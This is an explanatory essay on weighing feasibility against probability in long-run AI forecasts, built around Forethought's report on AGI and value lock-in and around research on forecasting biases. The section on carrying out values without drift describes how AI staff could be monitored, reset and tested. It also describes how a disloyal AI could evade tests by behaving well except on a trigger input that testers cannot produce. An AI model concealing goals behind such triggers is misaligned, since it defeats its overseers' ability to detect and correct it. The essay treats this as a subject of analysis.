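# How to weigh technically possible futures against their probability in long-run AI forecasts

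## The difference between a possible future and a probable one

Long-run AI forecasts are predictions about the state of civilisation thousands or millions of years after people build machines that can do whatever a human can do. Much of the writing on the subject shows that some outcome could happen, or that it could last once it had happened. A forecast also needs a probability, because an outcome that people could bring about may still have almost no chance of happening.

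Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman keep the two claims apart in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long report on whether AI could make institutions and values last almost indefinitely. Its summary lists five views of what will happen to intelligent life:

- A: Humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years.
- B: Darwinian pressure will spread intelligent life among the stars and quickly push it toward maximal reproductive fitness.
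- C: Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to one particular "higher" goal that has nothing to do with reproduction, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- D: The choices of intelligent beings will stay unpredictable for ever. At no point will anyone be able to foresee what they will do over the next thousand years.
- E: People could hold many features of society steady for millions or trillions of years, but in many different shapes, so the long run depends on what happens early.

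On views A, B and C, the long run is more or less decided today. On D, it remains undecided. On E, it is undecided now but might be decided fairly soon, compared with the trillions of years that life could last. Forethought defends E, arguing that advanced AI would let an institution preserve and pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years.

The three authors acknowledge that most of that defence concerns what people could do. They add in brackets that a strong tendency toward one of the other outcomes could exist even though stability is possible. They think D is unlikely, but that someone could make a reasonable case that any one of the end-points in A, B and C is probable.

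Suppose engineers could build an institution that would uphold any constitution for a million years. A war might kill everyone before they finish it, as in A. Rival powers might devote all their resources to outgrowing each other and never agree to build it, as in B. Or people might reflect for centuries and then all choose the same constitution, and the result would look like C. E's claim about feasibility would remain true in each case.

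The last clause of E, that the long run depends on early events, requires both a range of possible shapes and people who would choose different ones and go through with it. Forethought grants a few pages later that the second condition may not hold. Perhaps almost nobody would build an ultra-stable institution with a goal they could not later change, and perhaps most people would reach similar ideas of the good if they thought for long enough. So E combines a claim about feasibility, which is compatible with A, B or C, with a claim about contingency, which needs evidence about what people want and will do.

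The words "almost certainly" in A also matter. Someone who gives extinction a 60 per cent chance (an invented figure) would reject A but still think extinction is the most likely outcome.

D is weaker because it covers all of future time. A single predictable millennium would refute it, and even a small yearly chance of settling into something stable adds up over a very long period. The unpredictability of the present is also little evidence for D. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose location is hard to predict one hour into her journey but easy to predict after five hours, when she will have reached her destination.

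### Four things that "possible" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences about what someone or something cannot do or be, each true for a different reason. One is that nobody can get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. That journey can illustrate all the senses of "possible" that matter here.

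Logical possibility is the least demanding kind of possibility. By the standard definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a statement is logically possible if it is consistent with the laws of logic. A journey that takes a thousandth of a second is therefore logically possible, but one that takes both less than an hour and more than an hour is not.

Travelling between London and New York in a thousandth of a second is physically impossible, because the cities are about 5,600 kilometres apart and light takes nearly a fiftieth of a second to cover that distance. A fifty-minute trip would need an average speed of about 6,700 kilometres an hour, which is physically possible, since spacecraft in low orbit go several times faster.

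Technological possibility concerns what humans can build, so a claim about it needs a date. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, complains in *If and Then* (2007) that writers on future technology often confuse it with physical possibility. The fifty-minute trip is impossible with the planes that airlines own today, as the encyclopedia says. But Bostrom counts a technology as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints, even if no one can make it yet. By that standard, a fast enough passenger craft is almost certainly possible.

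An outcome is feasible if actors with enough power and resources would probably achieve it if they tried, whether or not they will try. *Political Feasibility*, by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, gives a similar rough definition, in which a state of affairs is feasible if we could actually bring it about. For the fifty-minute trip, the actors would need landing sites, safety approval, neighbours who put up with the noise and a lot of money. A few rich governments that strongly wanted such a service could probably have one within some decades. Whether any government will want one is a separate question. Concorde flew between London and New York in about three and a half hours until 2003, and no airline has matched it since, which gives some reason for doubt.

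The "if they tried" can hide a lot. When Forethought says that an institution could pursue its agenda for millions of years, the condition is that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. Some political philosophers object to definitions of this kind because they leave out whatever stops people from trying in the first place. For forecasting, that omission is harmless so long as the obstacles come back in as a separate factor:

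P(outcome) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt) + P(no attempt) × P(outcome | no attempt)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious attempt to create an institution would succeed nine times in ten, but there is a 5 per cent chance that anyone makes one. If nobody does, there is a 2 per cent chance that something equivalent arises anyway. The probability of getting the institution or its equivalent is then (0.05 × 0.9) + (0.95 × 0.02), or about 6 per cent. A reader who saw only the nine in ten would greatly overestimate that probability.

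A forecaster can't drop the second term either, because extinction can happen without anyone aiming for it. Forethought suggests that even stable values might arise without much dedicated effort if technology stops changing, people stop dying of old age, AI systems are easy to align with any goal, and no goal gives its holders a competitive advantage.

Nordmann uses the term "if and then" syndrome for the mistake of treating the possible as probable. A sentence of this kind starts with a development that might happen and moves to a consequence that needs attention now, dropping the "if" along the way. One of his examples starts from the reasonable claim that if we could ever abolish ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. Without the "if", the claim becomes an accusation that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder.

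Nordmann compares this with the warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if current warming continues. People who hear that warning rightly ask whether the trend will continue and whether anyone can stop it. He was writing about nanotechnology and human enhancement, but the shortcut is just as easy to take with a million-year institution. An unlikely disaster may still deserve preparation if it would be bad enough, but the case for preparing then rests on a small probability, and whoever makes that case should state that probability.

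### Terms for a forecast

Forethought defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do all tasks at least as well and at least as cheaply as any particular human. The cost condition matters because an institution can run without human staff only if machines can do every job it needs done at a price it can pay. The definition does not require superintelligence. AI with the right stabilising features could take longer to develop than AGI itself, so the report does not claim that very stable institutions would be feasible as soon as AGI arrives. Its main assertions all assume that AGI exists, so a forecast built on them must either make the same assumption or include the chance that AGI never comes.

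An end-state is a broad condition of civilisation that could last for a very long time, such as extinction, unchecked competition or fixed values. A tendency is a process that makes entry into one end-state more likely from many starting points. B and C each combine a tendency with an end-state. In B, the tendency is Darwinian pressure and the end-state is a galaxy full of efficient reproducers. It is useful to separate them because the pressure could be real but too weak to produce that end-state before something else happens. Persistence is how long an end-state lasts once civilisation has entered it, measured by the yearly chance of leaving. A horizon is the date or span of time for which someone states a probability. The horizon in A is a million years, so a person could reject A and still expect extinction within a billion years.

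Forethought calls an institution very stable if a hyper-informed observer, who had watched millions of civilisations like ours, would give it a very high chance of lasting for a very long time. Even that observer would treat some things, such as the weather, as random. A forecaster who knows far less can say that an institution is 50 per cent likely to be very stable. This means there is an even chance that the observer would call it very stable, not that the institution has an even chance of surviving each century.

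Lock-in is an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes have a non-trivial probability. Human extinction is one example. Another is independent groups sending settlers into space in different directions, after which nobody can coordinate them all again. This would eliminate a whole class of futures without anyone having to choose values for the future. Forethought uses the term "global value lock-in" for cases where the range of values that powerful actors hold or might adopt narrows.

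Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) defines lock-in differently, as happening when key aspects of civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". Forethought rejects this definition because a forecaster would have to decide for whom change is impossible, including which beings count and what options each of them has. That is awkward when the beings in charge were designed to dislike certain changes, because they have the power to make those changes but never will.

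William MacAskill takes the same side in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He counts rulers who could revise their views but never will among the central cases of lock-in, and a test based on whether escape is possible misses them. He also criticizes the simpler idea that a locked-in state is one that persists. If either the United States or China became the dominant world power after the arrival of superintelligent AI, its form of government might change a great deal in later centuries, but which country had become dominant could still shape everything that followed.

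Defining lock-in by probabilities has two drawbacks. It requires someone to judge how much narrowing is enough to count, so the boundary isn't sharp. It also puts a rash decision to freeze one person's opinions in the same class as a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, though it remains willing to. Forethought acknowledges the second drawback, which matters little for forecasting because forecasters are trying to predict what will happen and don't have to judge whether it is wise.

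### From possible technology to capability, and from capability to use

Bostrom's well-known technological completion conjecture offers a partial argument from what is possible to what will happen. Under this conjecture, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, provided that scientific and technological development does not effectively cease. The order of research is thought to matter little in the end, because a neglected capability either turns up later by an indirect route or becomes easy to reach directly with a tiny effort as instruments and understanding improve.

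Bostrom presents this as a conjecture and names two ways it could be false. A technology might be physically possible but so hard to develop that no amount of effort would be enough. Or an important capability might depend on one particular technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues. The EA Forum wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture* drops the words "important" and "basic" and extends the claim to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow, which makes it harder to believe.

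The conjecture applies only if technological development continues, and that condition causes more trouble in long-run AI forecasting than in most subjects. Extinction would end all research, and Forethought mentions that a very conservative stable institution could halt technological progress to protect its values. Whether development continues therefore depends partly on which end-state arrives, so a forecaster who assumes that it continues has already ruled out some end-states.

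Even if the conjecture and its condition hold, it follows only that people will have the capability. Bostrom says explicitly that having a capability does not imply using it in a particular way, or at all. Use depends on the order in which technologies arrive, laws and customs, the choices of people and institutions, and luck. He thinks these are harder to predict than the capabilities themselves. For example, while Japan was fairly isolated, it almost completely suppressed the use of guns, a technology it already had. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government took up firearms again. Forethought says this was presumably out of fear of the well-equipped outsiders.

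If the conjecture holds, then, it supports the claim that someone will one day be able to build a million-year institution. To say whether anyone will, and whether something else will happen first, a forecaster has to work through several further questions, roughly in this order:

1. Test whether each proposed end-state is feasible.
2. List the rival end-states, without letting the way of dividing them distort their probabilities.
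3. Ask whether anyone would want to bring each one about and would act on it.
4. Estimate how hard competition and moral agreement pull toward particular end-states.
5. Combine the yearly chance of entering each end-state with its persistence.
6. Decide how far to trust the resulting numbers.
7. Rank the end-states and state the forecast, with its horizon.

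## Testing whether an end-state is feasible

Extinction and unchecked competition are clearly possible, since species die out and rivals compete all the time. It is much less obvious that people could fix a civilisation's values for millions of years, so that end-state is the best example for working through a feasibility test.

### The chance of success, given an attempt

The idea that something is feasible if capable actors would probably achieve it by trying comes from political philosophy. *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) defines feasibility as a reasonable probability of success conditional on trying, and rejects two simpler definitions. The first, bare possibility, is too broad. No law of logic or nature stops a person with no medical training from completing a delicate brain operation, yet nobody would call that feasible. The second, likelihood, is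 too narrow. A lazy father may be almost certain to stay in bed on Saturday and miss his daughter's hockey game, but going is still feasible because he would almost certainly get there if he tried.

Gilabert and Lawford-Smith turn this into two tests, which Hamlin (2017) sets out in *Feasibility Four Ways*. Under the first, which has a yes-or-no answer, an outcome is feasible for someone only if bringing it about would break no hard constraint, such as a law of physics. Under the second, one outcome is more feasible than another if an attempt at it is more likely to succeed, given the soft constraints that vary from one situation to the next.

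A million-year institution probably passes the first test, because nobody knows of a physical law against one. How well it does on the second test depends on who is trying to create it, what resources they have and what they would have to give up to succeed.

It matters who is trying, because a group may not be able to act as a single agent. *The feasibility issue*, by Southwood, points out that even if every member of a group can do her part in a joint activity, it remains an open question whether the members can work together. The great powers, for example, could try to build an institution only if they first organised themselves well enough to act as one. Southwood also describes a problem case for his own earlier definition of feasibility. Suppose the swimmer Michael Phelps is so terrified of jellyfish that he can't bring himself to enter the water to save someone, although the jellyfish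 there are harmless. He would succeed if he tried, so the definition makes the rescue feasible, and many people think that is wrong. Forecasters can handle such cases by separately estimating the chance of an attempt, which here is close to zero.

Feasibility depends on resources, including what people know. Hamlin gives the example of space flight in the early twentieth century, which the laws of nature allowed but nobody knew how to achieve. He adds that actions may each be feasible without being "co-feasible", because doing one can use up resources that another needs.

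Some philosophers define the feasible as whatever people can achieve without undue sacrifice. Southwood objects that a proposal requiring extreme sacrifice may still be feasible, and may even be the best choice if the alternatives require more. A forecaster should therefore state the chance of achieving an end-state and the sacrifice it would require separately.

### Exploratory engineering

Nobody has tried to build a million-year institution with AGI, so there are no past attempts from which to calculate a success rate. The engineer K. Eric Drexler developed a method for cases like this, called exploratory engineering, when he was arguing that people could one day build machines to atomic precision. It involves designing and analysing systems that nobody can make yet, using only physical laws that scientists already understand.

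In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler designed a tiny computer that worked by sliding rods back and forth. He expected electronic designs to be faster, but he could calculate the rods' behaviour with more confidence. The rod computer gave a lower limit on what such machines could do, whether or not anyone wanted to build one.

An exploratory designer picks parts that are easy to analyse, even if better parts probably exist, and leaves a wide margin wherever a figure is uncertain. A design that holds up shows that at least one route to the goal works, but a failed design is only weak evidence that the goal is infeasible, because some other design might succeed.

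Forethought argues for stable institutions in much the same way. It focuses on AI of roughly human ability, which it understands better than superintelligence. It also assumes a hypothetical institution with uncontested power and expensive safeguards that a real one might not need. Its argument has three parts, and some come much closer to Drexler's standard than others.

### Preserving values as information

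The first claim is that AGI would let people preserve a detailed account of their values for as long as they liked without losing any of it. Before writing existed, people could only teach their values to the next generation, which introduced errors each time. Writing helped, but it records too little for anyone now to find out what the Bible's writers would have thought about a moral problem created by a new technology.

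With AGI, people could store whole minds, and later generations could ask them new questions. These minds might be emulations of human brains, if someone invents them, or AI systems that had spent years discussing with an institution's founders how to apply its principles to difficult cases.

A stored mind is a very long string of digits, and engineers know how to protect those. The simplest way is to keep several copies and go with the majority. Suppose, as an illustration, that each copy has a 1 per cent chance of having a particular digit wrong, and that errors in different copies are independent. A majority of three then fails when two or more copies are wrong:

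P(failure) = (3 × 0.01² × 0.99) + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

This is about 0.03 per cent. With nine copies, at least five must be wrong at the same time, which happens about once in 80 million tries.

There are better methods than simple copying. Forethought cites a theorem of information theory which implies that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently long message can have an arbitrarily small chance of error with only a modest multiple of extra storage. Computers can also protect calculations by doing each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common answer. The total work for a calculation of *w* steps then grows in proportion to *w* log *w*, which remains manageable even when *w* is huge.

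All of this depends on errors being independent. Suppose there is also a 0.1 per cent chance that something corrupts every copy at once, such as a fault in a design that they share. The chance of failure becomes 0.001 + 0.999 × P(majority fails), again with invented figures:

| Copies | Independent errors only | With a 0.1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
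| 9 | 0.000001% | just over 0.1% |

A million copies would still fail 0.1 per cent of the time. Beyond about five copies, adding more makes almost no difference, and only tackling the common cause of failure will help.

Keeping copies on different continents protects against local physical damage, such as a meteor strike. Suppose an institution keeps five widely scattered copies, accidents have a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying each copy on any given day, and staff replace a lost copy within the day. The chance of losing all five on the same day is then one in a million billion, or about 0.04 per cent over a billion years. The main remaining dangers are worldwide catastrophes and deliberate attacks.

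Once AGI exists, any well-funded organisation could try this, and it would be cheap if the organisation protected a few crucial minds rather than every file it owned. Forethought describes this part of the argument as solid, and this part also comes closest to Drexler's standard because the failure rate can be calculated from a formula.

### Carrying out values without drift

A perfect record of someone's values does not make anyone act on them. The institution also needs staff who share those values and keep them. In the second part of the argument, Forethought claims that enough investment could produce AI systems that would serve as such staff.

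First, the founders would have to solve alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Forethought acknowledges that this could be very difficult, but thinks that founders of a dominant institution would face a relatively simple version. Human-level systems would be enough, so the founders would not need to control anything much smarter than themselves. They could use slow and inefficient methods, because they could ban unaligned systems that would otherwise outcompete theirs. Their AI also would not need to match their values exactly. If its task were to stop people using weapons of mass destruction, for example, it could classify borderline cases differently than its makers would, as long as it stopped every flagrant use.

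The three authors think this simpler problem can probably be solved with enough time and money. They expect that misaligned AI systems will probably rule the world if people deploy AGI widely before solving it. Failing to solve it would therefore be unlikely to bring back ordinary human politics.

Alignment could also weaken over time. Error correction ensures that a computer stores data and runs programs correctly, but a program that learns can change its aims even when it runs correctly. An AI system has to learn new facts and adjust its habits to be useful, and it can do this safely if engineers can keep its goals in a separate component. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and the same may be true of an AGI's values. Goals also depend on concepts, and it is unclear what would happen to a goal if the meaning of its concepts shifted.

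Forethought answers that the institution could remain stable even if individual AI systems drifted. Before an important or unfamiliar decision, it could start a fresh copy of an original AI, which would have had no chance to drift. It could also start several copies, brief them differently and have them debate. Systems with routine jobs could be reset often to a tested state. Where a job required long experience, less experienced supervisors could watch for catastrophic actions, even if they could not judge every detail. Testers could put copies through simulated crises and study their internal computations for signs of disloyalty.

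Majority votes among such systems would remove effectively random drift but do little about a weakness that all the systems share, which is another form of the common cause in the table. If one copy is persuaded by a mistaken argument, they may all be. Giving the copies different briefings makes this less likely, but nobody can say by how much.

Testing could also miss a disloyal AI that behaves well except when it meets an input that it can recognise but testers cannot produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Forethought suggests supervising a system whenever it receives such an input, and developing tools that reveal its goals directly. It thinks these tools would more likely than not become good enough if an institution were willing to pay a great deal for them.

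As a last resort, the institution could keep its AI systems away from any question that might change their values. At the extreme, it would halt progress in philosophy, and then in technology and society.

Given these options, Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. Forethought is less certain about this part than the others. It knows of no credible objection to total stability, but it has no argument that rules out every possible source of drift. By Drexler's standard, this is a sketch with many safeguards and no way to calculate how often they would fail.

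The claim also covers a wide variety of values, but not all. Some values count against lock-in itself, and others can conflict with one another when circumstances change. Forethought imagines an institution that aims to stay in power, obey its people and leave their beliefs alone. If a new technology led the people to want a different institution, these aims would no longer be co-feasible in Hamlin's sense, and the institution would have to give up at least one.

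For this second part, the people who must try are founders with plenty of time and no dangerous rivals, and they need alignment methods that do not exist yet. What they would have to give up could range from extra computing power for tests to all further intellectual progress.

### Preventing disruption

An institution with faithful staff could still fall to a disaster or an enemy. In the third part, Forethought assumes a "dominant institution", which has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of reliably aligned AI workers, and will try to keep its power for as long as possible.

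Toby Ord estimates about a 1 in 10,000 chance that natural disasters will cause human extinction or permanent collapse this century. A million years contains 10,000 centuries, so if the risk stayed the same, a civilisation as fragile as ours would have about a 63 per cent chance of succumbing in that time. The case for a civilisation lasting millions of years therefore depends on machines being hardier than people.

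There are good reasons to think an AI civilisation could survive natural disasters. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight for years and kills plants. An AI civilisation could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust cleared, and biological diseases would not affect it. One or two billion years from now, the ageing sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life, but Forethought thinks millions of years would be more than enough time to reach other solar systems.

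If AI workers did every essential job, the institution could survive a general strike and would have no human army to mutiny. Human opponents would have to attack it, and it could assign an AI to watch each of them. Forethought estimates that enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy.

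Universal surveillance would therefore require cheaper computers or a much richer world. Forethought reports that the price of computation has fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. Even a sixfold fall each decade would cut the cost to about $20 trillion a year within twenty years. Current types of hardware are approaching their physical limits, but Forethought expects that AGI would speed up progress and increase wealth.

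The institution might only need to stop people from acquiring weapons that could destroy the world and from settling in space without permission, rather than watch everyone. The authors are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a highly centralised world might be vulnerable to a single hack that a decentralised one would survive.

In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and philanthropy, asks why powerful rulers of the past could not keep things as they were. The causes he lists include ageing and death, the replacement of one generation by the next, limited control over events, and natural changes such as shifts in climate. He argues that advanced technology could remove all of these, but he doubts that it would end attacks by rival societies. He says he is far from confident in this reasoning.

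Forethought calls the third part solid, but the argument assumes that the institution is already dominant. A large majority of world powers would have to set it up, and because they are not a single agent today, they would first have to reach an agreement.

### How long stability could last

The argument needs all three parts, so it can be no more probable than its least probable part. For example, if a reader gave the claim about drift a 60 per cent chance, they could give the whole argument no more than 60 per cent.

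Forethought is especially confident that a civilisation could preserve its values for millions of years on Earth, because it could last that long without economic growth or new technology. If it is willing to give those up, it can avoid changes in its values quite easily. Over billions or trillions of years, it would have to travel through space and might meet alien civilisations. Unknown physical events could also intervene, since the universe is only about 13 billion years old and people have studied it scientifically for just a few hundred years.

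The authors think aliens are the most likely of these to upset an otherwise stable society. Apart from aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. They also argue that, as a robust minimum, we should assign a subjective probability of at least 20 per cent to such a society being feasible. Both estimates concern whether such a society is possible, not whether one will exist.

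The danger from aliens varies over time. Forethought cites models in which first contact is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions that favour alien life. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will probably have cut small clusters of galaxies off from one another. An institution that controlled a whole cluster by then would never meet outsiders again.

A civilisation would find it hard to stagnate and still last a trillion years. If it stopped technological progress too early, it would die with the Earth. It would have to keep inventing until it could settle other solar systems, and keep its values steady in the meantime.

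### Doubts about stable values

The economist Robin Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, challenges the idea that immortal AI would freeze anyone's values. He was replying to a book by William MacAskill, but his doubts are also relevant to Forethought's argument. He points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, yet their values often change greatly. Software is immortal in the same sense, but it changes and "rots", meaning that old programs gradually stop working properly.

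A long life is not enough to keep a dictator in power. Forethought cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if people did not age. But it also cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

However, Forethought's case rests on much more than long life. A firm keeps replacing its staff with people who have their own aims, while an AI-run institution could keep the same staff and check them against the originals. Software rot is a harder objection to answer. Programs rot largely because the machines and programs around them change. An institution could freeze those surroundings, which means stagnation, or keep updating its software, which brings back the risk of drift. Hanson's point therefore weakens the case for an institution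 that keeps learning and growing, but has little effect on the case for a stagnant one.

Hanson also argues that immortality would not bring about a takeover. Until recently, biologists thought individual bacteria were immortal, yet bacteria compete with one another. Hanson finds only one scenario in MacAskill's book that could even remotely put one power in charge of everything, an extremely rapid leap by a single AI, and he is sceptical of such leaps. Karnofsky gives a reason to take the possibility more seriously. If AI made research explosively fast, a lead of a few months could amount to several centuries of progress. Forethought, however, starts from an agreement among existing powers, which does not require a takeover. Hanson himself warns that central powers strong enough to limit competition might make values stable.

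Hanson adds that even a power ruling all of Earth's civilisation would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years, so the question is not whether it could rule forever. A forecaster with a million-year horizon can ignore this point.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about the long-term future and reducing suffering, addresses the second part of the argument more directly in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* He thinks goals will be very hard to preserve in complex systems. Future AI may be a society of many interacting systems with no overall goal written down. If its "values" are just the result of those interactions, nobody can preserve them by protecting a file. Digital minds are also easier to edit than brains, so goals might drift faster after AGI unless someone worked hard to prevent it.

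Tomasik also worries about self-improvement. He quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that an AI which cannot prove its changes correct is bound to go wrong over a billion of them. If each change has an independent chance *p* of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance that they survive *n* changes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-billion risk per change, the goals have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving a billion changes. To raise this to 99 per cent, the risk per change would have to fall to about one in 100 billion. Tomasik doubts that anyone could prove changes correct in the opaque learning systems that seem the most likely route to AGI.

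The calculation assumes that nobody catches a mistake. Forethought's institution could test every new version and go back to an earlier one if something looked wrong. It could also make far fewer changes. But a less capable system may be unable to judge a more capable one. One proposal is to make each new system only slightly stronger than its testers, and to use more testers with more computing power. This might work, but nobody has shown that it would keep working over a billion rounds.

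Tomasik concludes that goal preservation looks "pretty hard", but he allows that there may be clever solutions, and he expects agents with definite goals to have a strong incentive to protect them. Goal preservation could therefore still be feasible if powerful actors devote enough effort to it. Tomasik also expects a great deal of drift before anyone succeeds, so the values that finally last might be almost completely alien to people today. If so, fixed values could be a feasible end-state even though nobody alive now had much chance of preserving their own.

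Another objection is that we learn little from knowing an end-state is feasible if reaching it would sacrifice enough value. Suppose the only way to lock in a civilisation's values would waste 99 per cent of what the future could have been worth. Critics argue that this waste would matter much more than the fact that the method works.

A forecaster needs to know more than whether an end-state is feasible, because the sacrifices it requires affect the chance that anyone will try to reach it. Those sacrifices depend on the method. Scattering copies of a few minds around the world would cost a rich society almost nothing, but a ban on philosophy would preserve any mistakes the founders had made, and a ban on new technology might confine everyone to a doomed planet. An institution that cared about truth or growth might prefer to accept some risk of drift.

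## Listing the rival end-states without distorting their probabilities

The probability that a civilisation will fix its values depends partly on what else could happen to it, so a forecaster needs to list the alternatives. The listed outcomes should be exclusive, meaning that no two can both happen, and exhaustive, meaning that one of them must. Their probabilities then add up to 100 per cent, so raising one requires lowering another.

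### Repairing the list from A to E

Forethought's five views make a good exercise because they were not written as a list of outcomes. Some already contain a probability. The first repair is to remove it, so that "humanity will almost certainly die out" becomes "humanity dies out", and D and E become "values keep changing" and "values stay steady".

The outcomes still overlap. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Robin Hanson complains that MacAskill mixes up two ways values could stop changing. A power with stable values might take over the world and forbid any deviation. Or nobody takes over, but competition in a stable universe gradually selects the "fittest" values, which then remain the most common. A galaxy full of efficient reproducers whose goals have not changed for a million years fits both B and E, so a forecaster who gives B and E 30 per cent each may have counted it twice.

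Hanson also guesses that values would converge much faster under central organisations or "global mobs" that can regulate competition than under competition alone. If he is right, the two routes need separate estimates, so it is better to sort futures by what keeps values steady than to group them under a single heading of "stable values".

C also overlaps with E, because people who all reached the same moral view might build an institution to protect it. A overlaps with E too, because a misaligned AI could kill everyone and then pursue its own goals unchanged for a billion years. That future would count as both human extinction and stability for intelligent life.

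End-states can also overlap when one follows another. If rival powers compete for half a million years and then destroy one another, B and A both come true. The simplest solution is to ask which condition will hold on a particular date. The table below uses a date one million years from now, and each future belongs in the first row that fits it.

| Condition in a million years | Test | Original view |
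|---|---|---|
| Extinction | No intelligent beings descended from humans or their machines survive | A, in part |
| Unchecked competition | Rivalry decides which goals control most resources, whether or not those goals have settled | B, and part of E |
| Moral agreement | Most groups share the same steady goals because they reached them through reflection | C, and part of E |
| Fixed values | One power, or a pact between powers, keeps the main goals steady | Most of E |
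| Continued openness | The main goals are still changing, and rivalry is not the main reason | D, in part |
| None of these | Anything else | None |

The last row makes the list exhaustive by covering every other outcome. These include values that stay steady although nobody protects them, a few surviving villages too poor to control much, a galaxy divided so evenly between different processes that none predominates, and outcomes nobody has thought of yet.

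Someone who mainly wants to know whether humans will survive, for example, should split the middle rows into futures with people and futures with only machines. Any such split is logically harmless, but it can change the probabilities people assign.

### How headings change the numbers

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this effect with diagrams of reasons a car might not start. The diagrams had four to eight branches, such as a weak battery or a defective ignition system, with a final branch for all other problems. Participants estimated how many of 100 imagined cases of a car failing to start belonged to each branch.

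Some participants saw a full diagram, while others saw one with three of the main branches removed. The second group should have moved all the cases from the missing branches into "all other problems". Judging by college students' estimates for the full diagram, that branch's share should have risen from about 8 per cent to about 47 per cent, but it rose to only 14 per cent. Experienced mechanics did better, but their figure for other problems still rose by only about half as much as it should have.

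The researchers also found that people gave a cause more weight when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Adding detail without adding branches had small effects. The experiment does not show which diagram gave the more accurate figures, but figures from different diagrams conflicted, so they could not all be right.

A follow-up, *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), tested three explanations. People might fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust the diagram to include everything important. The results suggested that difficulty thinking of causes is a broad threat to such estimates, and that uncertainty about categories sometimes adds to the error. Forecasters will probably give "none of these" too little probability because, unlike mechanics, who have at least seen cars with the missing faults, they have never seen a civilisation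 reach an end-state.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, *s*, which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is then:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

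Replacing a general description of an outcome with a list of its parts, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to increase the outcome's support. Suppose "unchecked competition" and "anything else" each have a support of 1, so that competition gets 50 per cent. A forecaster then unpacks competition into rivalry between states, between companies and between AI systems, each with a support of 0.6. Competition now has a support of 1.8 and a probability of 1.8 / 2.8, or 64 per cent, although the forecaster has learned nothing new. Tversky and Koehler found the same pattern when they asked students about causes of death. The students gave natural causes an average probability of 58 per cent, but their estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73 per cent.

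The students might have taken the mention of cancer as a hint that it is common, so Tversky and Koehler tested a question that nobody could take as a hint. They asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 per cent.

Tversky and Koehler also found that probability estimates for two alternatives usually add up to about 100 per cent, while estimates for longer lists add up to more. A forecaster who asks "this, or something else?" of each of the table's six rows should therefore expect a total above 100 per cent. The excess is larger when the evidence fits several outcomes at once, an effect Koehler, Brenner and Tversky examined in more detail in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*. Rapid progress in AI is evidence of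 this kind because it makes extinction, fierce competition and very stable institutions all easier to imagine. A forecaster might raise the probabilities of all three without noticing that the probability of something else has to fall.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely

Adding an event to a story can never make the story more probable, because one more thing must then happen. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested whether professionals follow this rule at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Their 115 participants were mostly analysts from industry, universities and research institutes, and many used scenarios in their work.

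One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations at some point in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by a complete suspension of relations. The geometric means of their estimates were 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and suspension together. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though the combined scenario cannot be more likely than the suspension it includes.

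A question about oil produced a smaller error. Forecasters gave a 0.22 per cent probability to a 30 per cent fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36 per cent to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suspected the error was smaller because a large fall in consumption already brings high prices to mind.

The forecasters may have misread the question and estimated how likely a suspension would be if Russia invaded. The researchers checked for this misreading in a separate study about heart attacks. Some students wrongly gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. Their average estimate for the combined group was 45 per cent. Other students, asked directly what share of men over 55 had had a heart attack, gave an average of 59 per cent. The students who made the error were therefore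 not just estimating the share of men over 55 who had had a heart attack, although that higher figure may have pulled their estimates up.

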